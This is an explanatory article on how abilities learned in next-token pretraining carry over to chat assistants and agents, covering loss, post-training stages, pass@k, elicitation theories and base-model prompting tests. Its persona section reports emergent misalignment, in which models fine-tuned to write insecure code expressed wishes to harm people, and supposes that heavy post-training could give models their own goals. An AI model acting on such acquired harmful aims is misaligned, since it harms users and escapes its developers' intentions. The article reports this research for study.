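# How abilities learned from next-token prediction carry over to chat and agentic tasks

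## From text predictor to chat assistant and agent

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and so do agents, which carry out long tasks by using software tools. Developers build these models in two broad steps. First they train the network to predict text from web pages, books and code, which produces a base model. Then they train the base model further, in a shorter stage called post-training, to make it useful to people.

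*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents both steps for an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. The 32-billion-parameter version took about 47 days of base training and about 9 days of post-training. After base training the model continued documents, and after post-training it answered questions, wrote programs and solved competition mathematics. The question is how much of that ability it already had when base training ended.

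### Tokens, loss and perplexity

The pieces of text are called tokens. A token can be a short word, a fragment of a longer word, a punctuation mark, or a run of spaces in code. A small program called the tokenizer cuts text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Instella-MoE, an open model from September 2026, has a vocabulary of 128,896 entries (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026, *Instella-MoE Technical Report*).

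During pretraining, the network receives the beginning of a passage and estimates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The training program then adjusts the network's parameters to slightly raise the probability of the token that actually came next. It repeats this for trillions of tokens. People don't need to label the data, because the text already contains the correct next token.

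Pretraining loss measures how good the predictions have become on text outside the training data. For a text of T tokens it is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities that the model gave to the true tokens:

L = −(1/T) · Σ ln P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Cross-entropy and log-perplexity are other names for the same quantity. Perplexity is its exponential, e^L.

Suppose a model gives three successive correct tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, so the loss, which is their average, is about 0.77, and the perplexity is about 2.15. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among slightly more than two equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

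In November 2026, OpenAI published log-perplexity for its base models. Raschka (2026) points out in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that this metric measures prediction, not success at tasks. A model can predict text well on average and still fail a task, because the average weights every token equally. Suppose one digit in a 200-token worked solution decides whether the answer is right. A model that gives the correct digit a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.9 will nearly always fail the problem, but its average loss on that text will be only about 0.02 higher.

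### How a continuation becomes a reply

To generate text, a program samples one token from the model's probabilities, appends it, runs the model again on the longer text, and repeats. A base model therefore produces a likely continuation of a document. Given "What is the capital of France?", for example, it might continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

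Lambert also shows how Llama 3.1 405B, a large base model from Meta, continued the opening words of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It correctly named George W. Bush, but then went on to executive orders, gambling law and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained version of Llama 3.1, gave only the name and the dates of his two terms. The base model could already produce the fact, but it took post-training to produce a usable answer.

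Part of the remedy is a text format called a chat template, which wraps each message in markers that name the speaker and ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. A model fine-tuned on many texts in this format is likely to continue with an answer. Hugging Face's developer guide *Chat templates* stresses that chat models still only continue a sequence of tokens. If a developer leaves off the final marker, the model may continue the user's message instead. The choice of markers is arbitrary, and the guide shows two chat models built on the same base model that use different ones.

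Format can also make a benchmark score misleading. Ettinger and colleagues tried adding chat-formatted examples, with their special markers, before post-training. The score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 49 to 0. When the same template was written in ordinary characters, the score was 46. The model had started to include the markers in its output, and most of the drop occurred because the scoring program could not find the answer among them.

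### The training pipeline

Pretraining uses nearly all of the data: up to 5.9 trillion tokens for Olmo 3 and 7.1 trillion for Instella-MoE.

The next phase, mid-training, uses a smaller and more selective mixture of data. *OctoThinker* (2025) repeats a report that the term first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines the phase mostly by its position and size. It uses less data than pretraining and typically more than post-training, and it mixes code, mathematics and instruction-formatted text with ordinary pretraining data. Olmo 3's mid-training used 100 billion tokens, under 2% of the total. During this phase, the 7-billion-parameter model's average score on a group of mathematics tests rose from 23.5 to 59.8.

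Developers would once have saved some of that mixture for post-training. Ettinger and colleagues included instructions with answers, and "thinking traces", which are long written-out chains of reasoning generated by other models. When they removed this material from a trial mixture and kept the number of tokens equal, the average mathematics score fell from 48.7 to 43.1. A recent "base model" may already have trained on many instructions and worked solutions. The final stage of base training then increases the length of text the model can handle at once, from about 8,000 tokens to about 65,000 for Olmo 3.

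Post-training begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which continues next-token training on examples of the desired behaviour. Lambert notes that the loss function is the same as in pretraining but is not applied to the prompt, so the model learns to produce replies rather than user questions. SFT for Olmo 3's reasoning version used about 2.3 million examples, with reasoning generated by other models.

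Reinforcement learning (RL) works on the model's own attempts. The training program samples replies to a prompt, scores them, and changes the parameters so that high-scoring replies become more likely. In RL from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022, the score comes from a reward model, a second network trained on pairs of replies that people had ranked. Since that network is only a stand-in for human judgement, developers usually add a brake:

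maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here r(x, y) is the score of reply y to prompt x, π is the model in training, π₀ is the starting model, and KL measures how far the probabilities of π have moved from those of π₀. A large β keeps π close to π₀. Many open projects skip the reward model and train the model directly on the preference pairs, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). Ettinger and colleagues did this with 200,000 prompts, taking the preferred replies from a large Qwen model and the rejected replies from a very small one.

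RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR) scores outputs with an automatic check instead of a model of human preferences. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) describes a rule that compares the output with a reference answer. If the output is a program, the check can run it against tests. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) writes the objective as maximising E[r(o, a)], the expected reward for output o when the known answer is a. Pretraining rewards the model for matching a particular text token by token, whereas RLVR scores the whole output and gives the same reward to any route that ends in the right answer.

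Common versions of reinforcement learning compare several attempts at the same prompt and make the ones that score above the group's average more likely. If every attempt fails, none beats the average and the model learns nothing from the group, so Ettinger and colleagues discard such groups. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success and a group has eight attempts, about 85% of groups contain no success. If the model has no chance of success, it never learns anything from the problem.

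The stages raised some scores much more than others. On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 66.2 after SFT, 70.7 after DPO, 72.5 after RL and 78.1 after three more weeks of RL. Those extra weeks raised its score on IFBench, which tests precise instruction-following, from 47.6 to 68.1. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, rose only from 85.3 after SFT to 86.4 at the last checkpoint.

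Recipes now differ most in their final stages. Liu and colleagues ran the same order of stages for Instella-MoE and ended with multi-teacher on-policy distillation, in which several specialist models guide one final model on text it generates. Post-training's share of computing has also grown. Lambert puts it at about 5% for DeepSeek R1, which popularised RLVR in early 2025, and says that RL has since made up a growing share of the cost of frontier models.

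### The agent loop

An agent is the same kind of model placed in a loop. A surrounding program, called the scaffold or harness, gives the model a task and a description of the available tools, such as a search engine or a command line. The model writes some reasoning and then a tool request in a set format. The scaffold detects the request, runs the tool, appends the result to the text and calls the model again. This repeats until the model writes a final answer or the run reaches a preset limit. The full record of reasoning, actions and results is called a trajectory. The model processes it as one growing document, parts of which it did not write.

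Small error rates matter much more in long tasks than in chat. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and no error can be repaired, a 100-step task succeeds only about 37% of the time. Agents therefore need to notice and recover from failures, but ordinary web text contains few complete records of anyone doing this with tools.

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), at the Chinese company Alibaba, argued for changing the base model because post-training an ordinary one has to teach it both to act as an agent and to match expert demonstrations, and these two goals interfere with each other. They added a stage of next-token training between pretraining and post-training, using about 300 billion tokens of agent data and related reasoning text. Much of this data consisted of plans and first tool requests that a model had written without running any tool, which kept the cost down. If they are right,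 agentic ability depends on what the model learned to predict before fine-tuning, and general web text alone is a poor source of that ability.

### Measuring what a model can do in k attempts

A single attempt at a task can't separate whether a model can ever solve it from how reliably it does. The standard way to separate them is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, pass@1 is 2%. The chance that 128 independent attempts all fail is 0.98¹²⁸, or about 8%, so pass@128 is about 92%.

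In practice nobody knows the true success rate. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper on OpenAI's early coding model Codex, therefore draw n samples for each problem, count the c correct ones, and average this estimate over problems:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, so the fraction is the share of possible groups of k samples that contain no correct one. If one of ten samples is correct and k = 5, half of all groups of five include the correct sample, so the estimate is 50%. Plugging the observed rate of 10% into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives only 41%, and this shortcut underestimates on average. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) states that the estimator assumes the samples are independent draws from the model and n is reasonably large relative to k.

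Codex solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one sample per problem, and 70.2% when at least one of 100 samples had to be correct. Chen and colleagues give per-sample success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 for three of the problems. Codex would almost always fail the third problem with one sample, but would solve it about 39% of the time with 100.

Researchers read such a gap as an ability that is present but unreliable. Drawing more samples helps only if the model already gives correct solutions some real probability. The model lacks a way to put most of its probability on those solutions or to pick them out afterwards. A further-tuned version of Codex solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample. Using the unit tests to choose among 100 samples raised this to 77.5%, while choosing the sample with the highest average token probability raised it to 44.5%.

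This interpretation has weaknesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has about a 12% chance of solving a problem at least once in 128 attempts. Results also depend on sampling settings. Chen and colleagues found that, for one mid-sized model, the best setting for a single attempt was far less random than the best setting for 100. Finally, an average doesn't show how success is spread across problems. A pass@1 of 2% could mean that the model solves each problem one time in fifty, or that it always solves 2% of the problems and never solves the rest, in which case pass@128 is still 2%.

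### Elicited, recombined or new

One account, which Lambert calls the elicitation theory, is that the base model can already do the task and post-training only makes it do so reliably and on request. Lambert's example is OLMoE, a small open model whose average score rose from 35 to 48 with new post-training on largely unchanged pretraining. That gain alone is weak evidence for the theory, since the new post-training data could also have taught the model new things. Lambert expects the theory to hold for light post-training, but less so for the heavy RL used on frontier models.

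On a second account, the base model can carry out each part of a task but almost never combines them, and later training teaches it to do so. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, distinguishes whether the model can perform each component skill separately from whether a feasible number of samples includes a full solution. In experiments with small models on artificial tasks, some models that performed every component reliably gained nothing from RL because they never produced a complete solution. A modest amount of supervised practice at combining the components was enough for RL to start producing gains.

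The third possibility is that later training teaches something new. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) suggests that this takes a lot of training. A model pretrained only on error-free mathematics solutions had not learned to correct mistakes, and full fine-tuning added the skill only if it ran for about as long as pretraining, which amounts to more pretraining.

The accounts make different predictions:

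| | Elicited | Recombined | Newly taught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model on the whole task, many attempts | Close to the post-trained model | Near zero | Near zero |
| Base model on the separate parts | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails on at least one |
| Later training needed | Little | Enough practice at combining to produce first successes | A lot, containing the missing skill |
| Gains on untrained tasks | Broad | New combinations of the same parts | Mostly near the taught material |
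| Best predictor of the final score | Quality of the base model | Base model's parts plus practice at combining | Content of the later training |

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) can each elicit existing capabilities or create new ones. The paper distinguishes the two by whether training makes behaviour the model could already reach more reliable or widens the range of behaviour it can reach.

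Whether a solution is within the base model's "reach" depends on how many attempts are sampled. A language model gives almost every string of tokens some tiny probability, so a solution is rarely impossible, but it may be too rare to find. One that turns up once in a million attempts will almost certainly not appear in 128, and the base model will look incapable. A laboratory that sampled a million attempts would more likely than not see it, and would describe the same training run as elicitation of an ability the model already had.

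## Theories of why predicting text teaches usable abilities

The elicitation and recombination accounts both assume that a base model has learned abilities, or at least their parts, from predicting text. Several theories try to explain why it would. Each is based on an exact proof or measurement in a simplified setting and applies to real models only if they are similar enough to that setting, so it helps to ask what each theory predicts and whether anyone has tested it.

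### Prediction as compression

The oldest argument starts from information theory. If a model assigns probability p to a token, a program can store that token in about −log₂ p bits, so a token with probability 0.25 takes about 2 bits. The total for a text is the pretraining loss on that text, measured in bits, so a better predictor is also a better compressor.

Memorised passages help a model compress new text only when they recur in it. Otherwise the model has to exploit regularities, many of which come from the process that produced the text. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a document containing the problem 347 × 28 and the start of a worked solution. A model that can't multiply has to spread its probability over the possible digits of the answer, 9,716, so it needs about 3.3 bits to encode each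 digit, or 13 bits in all. A model that can multiply needs almost none. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has also used a version of this argument.

*Simulators*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, argues that if a model's loss on unseen text kept falling, the model would eventually have to learn every pattern recorded in language, including common-sense reasoning and the pursuit of goals. The essay sets aside whether current methods can get anywhere near that point.

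This omission matters because real training stops at some finite loss, and the argument doesn't establish which abilities a model has by then. Thirteen bits is a negligible saving in a corpus of trillions of tokens, and a network might gain far more from learning the usual wording of legal boilerplate. The argument also doesn't show that training produces the multiplication algorithm instead of a patchwork of shortcuts that works on common problems. And a model might multiply correctly inside a textbook page but not when a user asks it to. Compression therefore gives a reason to expect abilities in general, but it doesn't reliably predict any particular one.

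### In-context learning as inference

Base models can often pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, with no change to their parameters. This is called in-context learning, and it is puzzling because pretraining never explicitly asks for it. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, argue that ordinary documents demand the same skill. A document usually sticks to one topic and format, which the model can't observe directly. To predict the next sentence well, it has to work out from the text so far what kind of document it is in. They call the hidden factor a concept, and an ideal predictor averages over the possibilities:

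P(output | prompt) = Σ P(output | concept, prompt) · P(concept | prompt)

Suppose a model has learned two kinds of document, one in which names are followed by nationalities and another in which they are followed by occupations. The second kind is four times as common, so before any examples the nationality task has a probability of 0.2. "Albert Einstein was" continues with "German" half the time in nationality documents and 5% of the time in occupation documents. Given the example "Albert Einstein was German", Bayes' rule multiplies each task's starting probability by how well it predicted the example, which gives 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 for nationality and 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 for occupation. The probability of the nationality task is now 0.10/0.14, or 71%. A second example with the same likelihoods, "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", raises it to 96%. If "Polish" also follows "Marie Curie was" half the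 time in nationality documents and 5% of the time in occupation documents, its probability rises from 14% with no examples to 48% with two.

A prompt like this is an unusual document, though, because biographies don't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". In their main theorem, Xie and colleagues prove that the prediction still converges on the right task as examples are added, provided that each example gives more evidence about the task than the unnatural joins between examples remove. In the toy case, each example favours nationality by a factor of 10. If each join were 12 times less likely in nationality documents than in occupation documents, more examples would push the model towards the wrong task.

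"An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference" tested its theory by training small networks on about 10 million tokens of artificial text generated from five hidden concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt, as the theory predicts. In-context learning failed when the training text came from a single concept, when it consisted of random transitions, or when the prompts used concepts absent from training. Rearranging the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points, although order would not matter to an ideal reasoner that treated the examples as independent.

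One of their results shows that two networks can predict text about equally well but differ widely in what they can do with a prompt. A 12-layer transformer, the type of network behind most language models, had a pretraining loss of 1.33 and an in-context accuracy of 81%. An LSTM, an older design, had a slightly worse loss of 1.35 but an accuracy of 96%. The LSTM's structure probably suited the artificial text used in the experiment, so the result doesn't show that LSTMs are better in general.

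It is less clear whether large models literally carry out this calculation or whether the formula only describes their behavior. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) uses the same formula but cautions that a model might not compute a weighted average, and proposes that in-context learning may include sudden jumps between hypotheses. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the Bayesian picture to activation steering, in which researchers alter a model's internal activity directly instead of changing its prompt.

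If in-context learning draws on what a model learned in pretraining, the match between pretraining tasks and later tasks should matter. In *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025) calculated this effect exactly for a simplified network. Each prompt lists inputs x and outputs y that follow a hidden linear rule, y = ⟨x, w⟩ + noise, and the network has to predict the next y. The weights w differ from prompt to prompt, and during pretraining they vary more in some directions than in others. The test error has one term that depends on the overall spread of the tasks and another that grows when the test tasks lie in directions that pretraining rarely covered.

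Adding more distinct pretraining tasks therefore lowers the error when they match the test tasks and can raise it when they don't. When few distinct tasks were available, training on a narrower mixture concentrated on the main directions sometimes did better than training on the exact test mixture.

Letey and colleagues then trained a small two-layer transformer and found a rank correlation of 0.99 between their mismatch measure and the model's errors. Two simpler measures reached 0.98 and 0.96, so how well the tasks match seems to matter much more than the exact formula used to measure it. All of these results concern linear regression in networks trained only on lists of examples. They apply to chat and agentic tasks only by analogy, though they fit Su and colleagues' argument for adding agent data before post-training.

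In *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model must be trained on human language to learn from examples in its prompt. They used Evo2, a family of models trained mostly to predict the next letter of DNA. They wrote 100 rules that turn one string of eight bits into another, for example by flipping every bit, and encoded the bits as DNA letters for Evo2 and as digits for the Qwen3 language models. Each prompt contained up to 128 examples of one rule and then a new input. In both families, accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of examples. With 128 examples, the two larger Evo2 models got more than 40% right and the largest Qwen3 model tested got nearly 35%. Always guessing the most common output in the prompt did worse and didn't improve with more examples.

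Evo2's lead means little, because the encoding was deliberately unfamiliar. Qwen3 scored only 12.5% on copying the input unchanged, a task it does easily when the examples have arrows and line breaks. But the DNA models' success is hard to explain if in-context learning depends on something peculiar to human language. Breslow and colleagues think this success supports the compression argument but is little help in judging the Bayesian one, since the tasks don't use concepts from pretraining.

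It also seems to conflict with the failure on unseen concepts in the artificial text. An idea that Xie and colleagues raise may reconcile the two. A model that has learned general operations, such as copying and reordering, could apply them to content it has never seen. In that case, "unseen" would have to mean unseen operations, and the model might still handle new combinations of familiar ones.

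### Modelling the people who wrote the text

Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that predicting text rewards a model for inferring what the text's writer believes and wants, because those determine what comes next. For example, to continue "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is", a good predictor needs some idea of what else a believer in sentient rutabagas would say.

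Andreas demonstrated this with a tiny encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another, and a third believed both, even where they contradicted each other. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 unsigned articles. Each article it generated mostly matched one type of author, and the types appeared in close to their original proportions. The network could therefore write articles that fitted one consistent set of beliefs, even though its output as a whole was contradictory. Halfway through an article, a simple classifier could identify the author type from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set that state to the average for the first type of author, 89% of the output fitted that type.

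Larger models of the time gave similar evidence. TruthfulQA is a set of questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. One model answered about 38% truthfully with a standard prompt, 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and less than 20% when the prompt was full of conspiracy theories. None of the prompts contained the answers. The model already had some of the correct ones, and a prompt alone could elicit them (in the earlier sense) more often by implying an author who would give them.

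Andreas also concluded that planning and long-term memory would need new modelling techniques. Planning can require an open-ended search, but a network with a fixed number of layers can do only a fixed amount of computation per token. Written-out reasoning, which Andreas discussed as a partial remedy, and agent loops with tools have since added a good deal of planning and memory to models that still work by predicting the next token.

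*Simulators* makes the idea more precise by distinguishing the simulator (the trained network) from the simulacra (the characters that appear in its output). The network is trained to predict accurately, but it can simulate characters with any aim, including opposing aims in the same scene, as skilfully as its own predictive ability allows. The essay calls this the prediction orthogonality thesis. Better prediction doesn't by itself produce better behaviour, because predicting people accurately includes predicting their mistakes.

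In what Marks and colleagues call the persona selection model, pretraining teaches the network to simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. If this is right, fine-tuning on an example should make the Assistant more like the kind of person who would have written it. This fits a finding known as emergent misalignment, in which models fine-tuned to write insecure code in reply to ordinary programming requests went on to express a wish to harm people. The effect disappeared when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, although the code was the same. On this account, the request matters because a person who secretly adds security holes to someone's program is probably malicious, while one who writes them on request may only be helpful.

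Studies of the networks' internals give some support to the idea that chat models inherit features from their base models. Marks and colleagues cite work that found an internal direction marking Assistant-like behaviour in both chat models and their base models. In the base models, it corresponded to helpful, professional human characters. In another study, less than 1% of the internal features that researchers identified were specific to the post-trained model. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that current methods may find inherited features more easily than new ones.

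The same essay reports a result that fits poorly with the strictest version of the account. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message that promised a harmless dice problem if a coin came up heads and a request to help poison a city's water if it came up tails. Asked to continue the user's text, the model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across many variants of the test, its base model gave each outcome a probability of about one half. Post-training had therefore also changed the model's predictions of text outside the Assistant's turns. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may leak into other text. This is plausible, but an account that can explain so many outcomes is hard to refute. The researchers are unsure how complete the account is, and expect that much heavier post-training could give models goals that don't come from any character.

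The persona account explains a model's manner and aims better than its competence. It suggests why a model that continues documents needs little further training to answer helpfully, since its training text already contains many examples of helpful people. But selecting the character of an expert programmer helps only to the extent that the network can predict what an expert would write.

### Combining skills into tasks nobody wrote down

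*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) offers a reason to expect that models trained to predict text can handle requests that had no matching examples in training. Arora and Goyal assume that each piece of text draws on a random mix of several skills, and that lower loss means the model makes comprehension errors on fewer pieces. Because the mix is random, improvement on whole pieces has to spread over most skills and most combinations of them. Under the usual relation between model size and loss, they estimate that a tenfold scale-up lets a model handle combinations of 2k skills about as well as the smaller model handled combinations of k skills.

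Most sets of five skills drawn from a thousand can't have been in the training data. There are about 8 trillion such sets, which is more than the number of tokens in Olmo 3's pretraining, and a passage that uses five skills takes many tokens.

A follow-up, *Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023), tested this by asking models for short texts on a given topic that displayed several randomly chosen language skills, such as a metaphor and a particular logical fallacy. GPT-4 did reasonably well with five skills at once, and the researchers calculated that it was unlikely to have seen many of those combinations before. But GPT-4 had also been through post-training, so the test can't show which abilities came from next-token prediction and which from post-training. Having every component skill also isn't always enough, as Qu's small models showed. Researchers have studied that problem in experiments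 on composing skills through reinforcement learning.

### Coverage: why later training has something to select

None of these theories explains why a base model that usually fails should be such a good starting point for post-training. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, address this directly. Their concern is whether the model gives good answers enough probability for repeated sampling to find them. They define

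Cov_N = P[ π(y | x) / π̂(y | x) ≥ N ]

where x is a prompt, y is a response drawn from the data, π is the probability of that response in the data and π̂ is its probability under the model. Cov_N is the share of responses that the model makes at least N times too rare. Despite the name, lower is better.

A model with lower average loss can still be less likely to produce the right answer over many attempts. Suppose each prompt has exactly one right answer. Model A gives that answer a probability of 1/8 on every prompt. Model B gives it a probability of nearly 1 on 90% of prompts and 1 in 20,000 on the rest. B has the lower average loss per answer, about 0.99 against 2.08, and with a single attempt per prompt it is right about 90% of the time, against 12.5% for A. With 64 attempts per prompt, A produces the right answer at least once on practically every prompt, while B still does so on only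 about 90%. Reinforcement learning could therefore reward occasional successes from A on every prompt, but on B's hard prompts there would almost never be a success to reward.

Chen and colleagues' central theorem shows that next-token training improves coverage even when the loss looks bad. If a model gives a training response at most 1/N of its true probability, the model's log-likelihood for that response is at least log N lower than the true distribution's. A model that did this to many responses would fit the training data worse than the true distribution does, so it couldn't be the best-fitting model. The resulting bound shrinks as the number of training examples grows and barely depends on response length, whereas the total prediction error over a response can grow in proportion to its length.

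Experiments tested this with small models on a graph-reasoning task. Prediction error grew with problem length, but coverage did not. During training, coverage sometimes got worse even as the average error kept improving, and coverage was the better predictor of success when the models were given many attempts.

The theorem assumes that some model of the chosen kind can match the data exactly and that training finds the best fit. For plain gradient descent, Chen and colleagues prove that coverage can still deteriorate with length, and that rescaling the updates removes the problem. Nobody can measure coverage on real web text, because the true probabilities are unknown. The theory's most important assumption is that the pretraining data already contains good responses to the task at some reasonable rate. This is fair for school mathematics, but much less so for long sessions with software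 tools, which web text rarely records.

### Objections to next-token training

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) describes a task on which next-token training fails even with suitable data. The model is given a star-shaped graph, in which several arms lead away from a central node, and has to write the path from the centre to a named end point. Only the first step is hard, because it requires looking ahead to find which arm leads to the end point. After that, each node has only one onward connection. In training, the model always receives the correct earlier nodes, so it quickly learns to follow the connections and gets almost every node right. That shortcut removes most of the training signal that could have taught it to look ahead. At test time it picks an arm at random, so with five arms it succeeds about 20% of the time.

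The researchers also found ways to avoid this failure. The task becomes easy if the model writes the path backwards from the goal, and in some cases training it to predict several future tokens at once also worked. Writing out reasoning before the answer can help too, as long as the training data includes some reasoning of this kind. Even a model that guesses randomly among five arms would pick the right one at least once in 20 attempts about 99% of the time, and reinforcement learning could then reinforce that choice. But if a task required ten such choices in a row, guessing would succeed about once in 10 million attempts, so reinforcement learning would rarely have a success to reinforce.

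*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) predicted that models would do worse when the right answer is an unlikely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood should be irrelevant. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden message was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable one. This result is expected under the compression argument, because rare text contributes little to the loss. In 2024 the same group tested o1, an early OpenAI model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. It did much better overall, and post-training had reduced its dependence on text frequency but not removed it.

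The most sweeping objection comes from Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist when he made it. He applies the arithmetic of long agent tasks to single tokens. If every token has a chance e of making the answer irrecoverably wrong, an answer of n tokens stays right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. The algebra is correct, but it assumes that errors are independent, equally likely at every token and impossible to fix. With e at 0.1%, a 5,000-token solution would succeed less than 1% of the time. Yet Olmo 3's reasoning model scored 78% on the AIME with solutions thousands of tokens long. If a solution is 5,000 tokens long, that score would imply about one fatal error per 20,000 tokens. Most tokens are nearly determined by the text before them, and a model that has learned to check its work can go back and fix a wrong step.

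## Tests of base models without further training

Olmo 3's mathematics score was measured after post-training, so it doesn't show how much of the skill the model had already learned from next-token prediction. A more direct test changes only a base model's prompt, not its parameters. If the model then succeeds, it already had the ability. A failure is harder to interpret, because a different prompt might have worked.

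### GPT-3's few-shot results

OpenAI ran the best-known early test on GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) compared three kinds of prompt. A zero-shot prompt contained only an instruction, a one-shot prompt added one worked example, and a few-shot prompt added as many examples as would fit in the model's context window, typically 10 to 100.

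On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 got 64.3% right with no examples in the prompt, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many. T5-11B, a smaller model fine-tuned to answer questions from memory, got 50.1%. Examples mattered much more on WebQuestions, another question set, where GPT-3's score rose from 14.4% to 41.5%. A few dozen examples can't supply the answers to new questions, so GPT-3 probably already had much of this knowledge but didn't give it in the expected form.

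LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. Nothing in the passage indicates that exactly one word is missing, so a model also gives probability to longer continuations. GPT-3 scored 76.2% with no examples, 72.5% with one fill-in-the-blank example, and 86.4% with several. Giving several examples in the same format lowered the accuracy of the smallest model in the study by almost 20%, so the ability to use examples depended on scale.

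GPT-3 still did poorly on some tests of reading comprehension and of whether one sentence follows from another. Its pretraining data contained parts of some test sets, though Brown and colleagues estimated that this had little effect on most scores. They left open whether the model learned tasks from the prompt or recognised tasks it had seen in pretraining.

### Chat behaviour from three examples

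These were mostly short tasks with short answers. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, tried to make a base model act as a chat assistant in the same way. Their prompt, called URIAL, contained general instructions and three questions with example answers, 1,011 tokens in all. They wrote the answers in the style of ChatGPT, with a friendly opening, a numbered list and a closing summary.

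"The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs" tested URIAL, a prompt that gives a base model instructions and a few example answers written in the style of a chat assistant. The test used 1,000 requests, and OpenAI's models graded the replies from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and safety. The base version of Llama 2 7B averaged 2.90 with a plain template, 3.18 with ordinary examples and 4.33 with URIAL, while Meta's own chat version averaged 4.47. Two stronger base models scored higher with URIAL than their official post-trained versions did, by 4.63 to 4.44 for Mistral 7B and by 4.74 to 4.67 for Llama 2 70B.

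Lin and colleagues also measured how far post-training had changed the models' predictions. They had a chat model write replies and then checked how highly its base model ranked each token the chat model had chosen. The base model ranked the chosen token first 77.7% of the time and in the top three 92.2% of the time. Most of the larger changes involved words that set the style or expressed caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "cannot".

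This supports the elicitation account for ordinary chat, but less strongly than the percentages make it seem. At each position, the base model was continuing text that the chat model had already started well. Like a low average loss, a high rate of agreement can hide misses on the few tokens that decide whether an answer is right. The graders also gave points for the style that the prompt demonstrated. Lin and colleagues found that the open models were weak at code and mathematics with or without URIAL, and said fine-tuning might still be necessary for tasks such as coding.

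In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) repeated the test on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations scored out of 10, and found larger gaps. Llama 3 70B averaged 6.40 with URIAL, against 8.74 for its post-trained version. They also had access to the base version of GPT-4, which scored 7.96 with URIAL on the first turn, one point below the released GPT-4. On the second turn it scored 5.04, against 9.03 for the released version.

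Base models prompted with URIAL scored low on second turns partly because each of URIAL's examples contained only one turn. When Zhao and colleagues extended the examples to two turns, Llama 3.1 8B's second-turn score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still short of the post-trained model's 7.73. Adding more examples stopped helping after 10 to 30.

Sampling settings explained some of URIAL's success. URIAL's tests had always taken the most probable token and applied a penalty for repetition. With those settings and no examples, the base version of Mistral 7B scored 6.61 on the first turn, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. So the base model already had much of the ability needed for single-turn chat and needed very little prompting to show it, while training helped much more with multi-turn conversation.

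### Why failures are hard to interpret

Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, object to judging base models by whether their answers are correct, because pretraining rewards likely text, whether or not it is correct. A good textbook may present a wrong answer to explain the mistake, and a base model that gives a wrong answer may be predicting that kind of passage.

Some researchers argue that a base model can answer a test question correctly without having the ability being tested. For example, a model could complete "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" with "C" by picking the only letter that has appeared once, without using logic. This objection is strongest for short questions, where a simple word pattern can produce the answer. It is much weaker for a task such as repairing a large program, where a model has to find the fault, edit the right file and pass tests.

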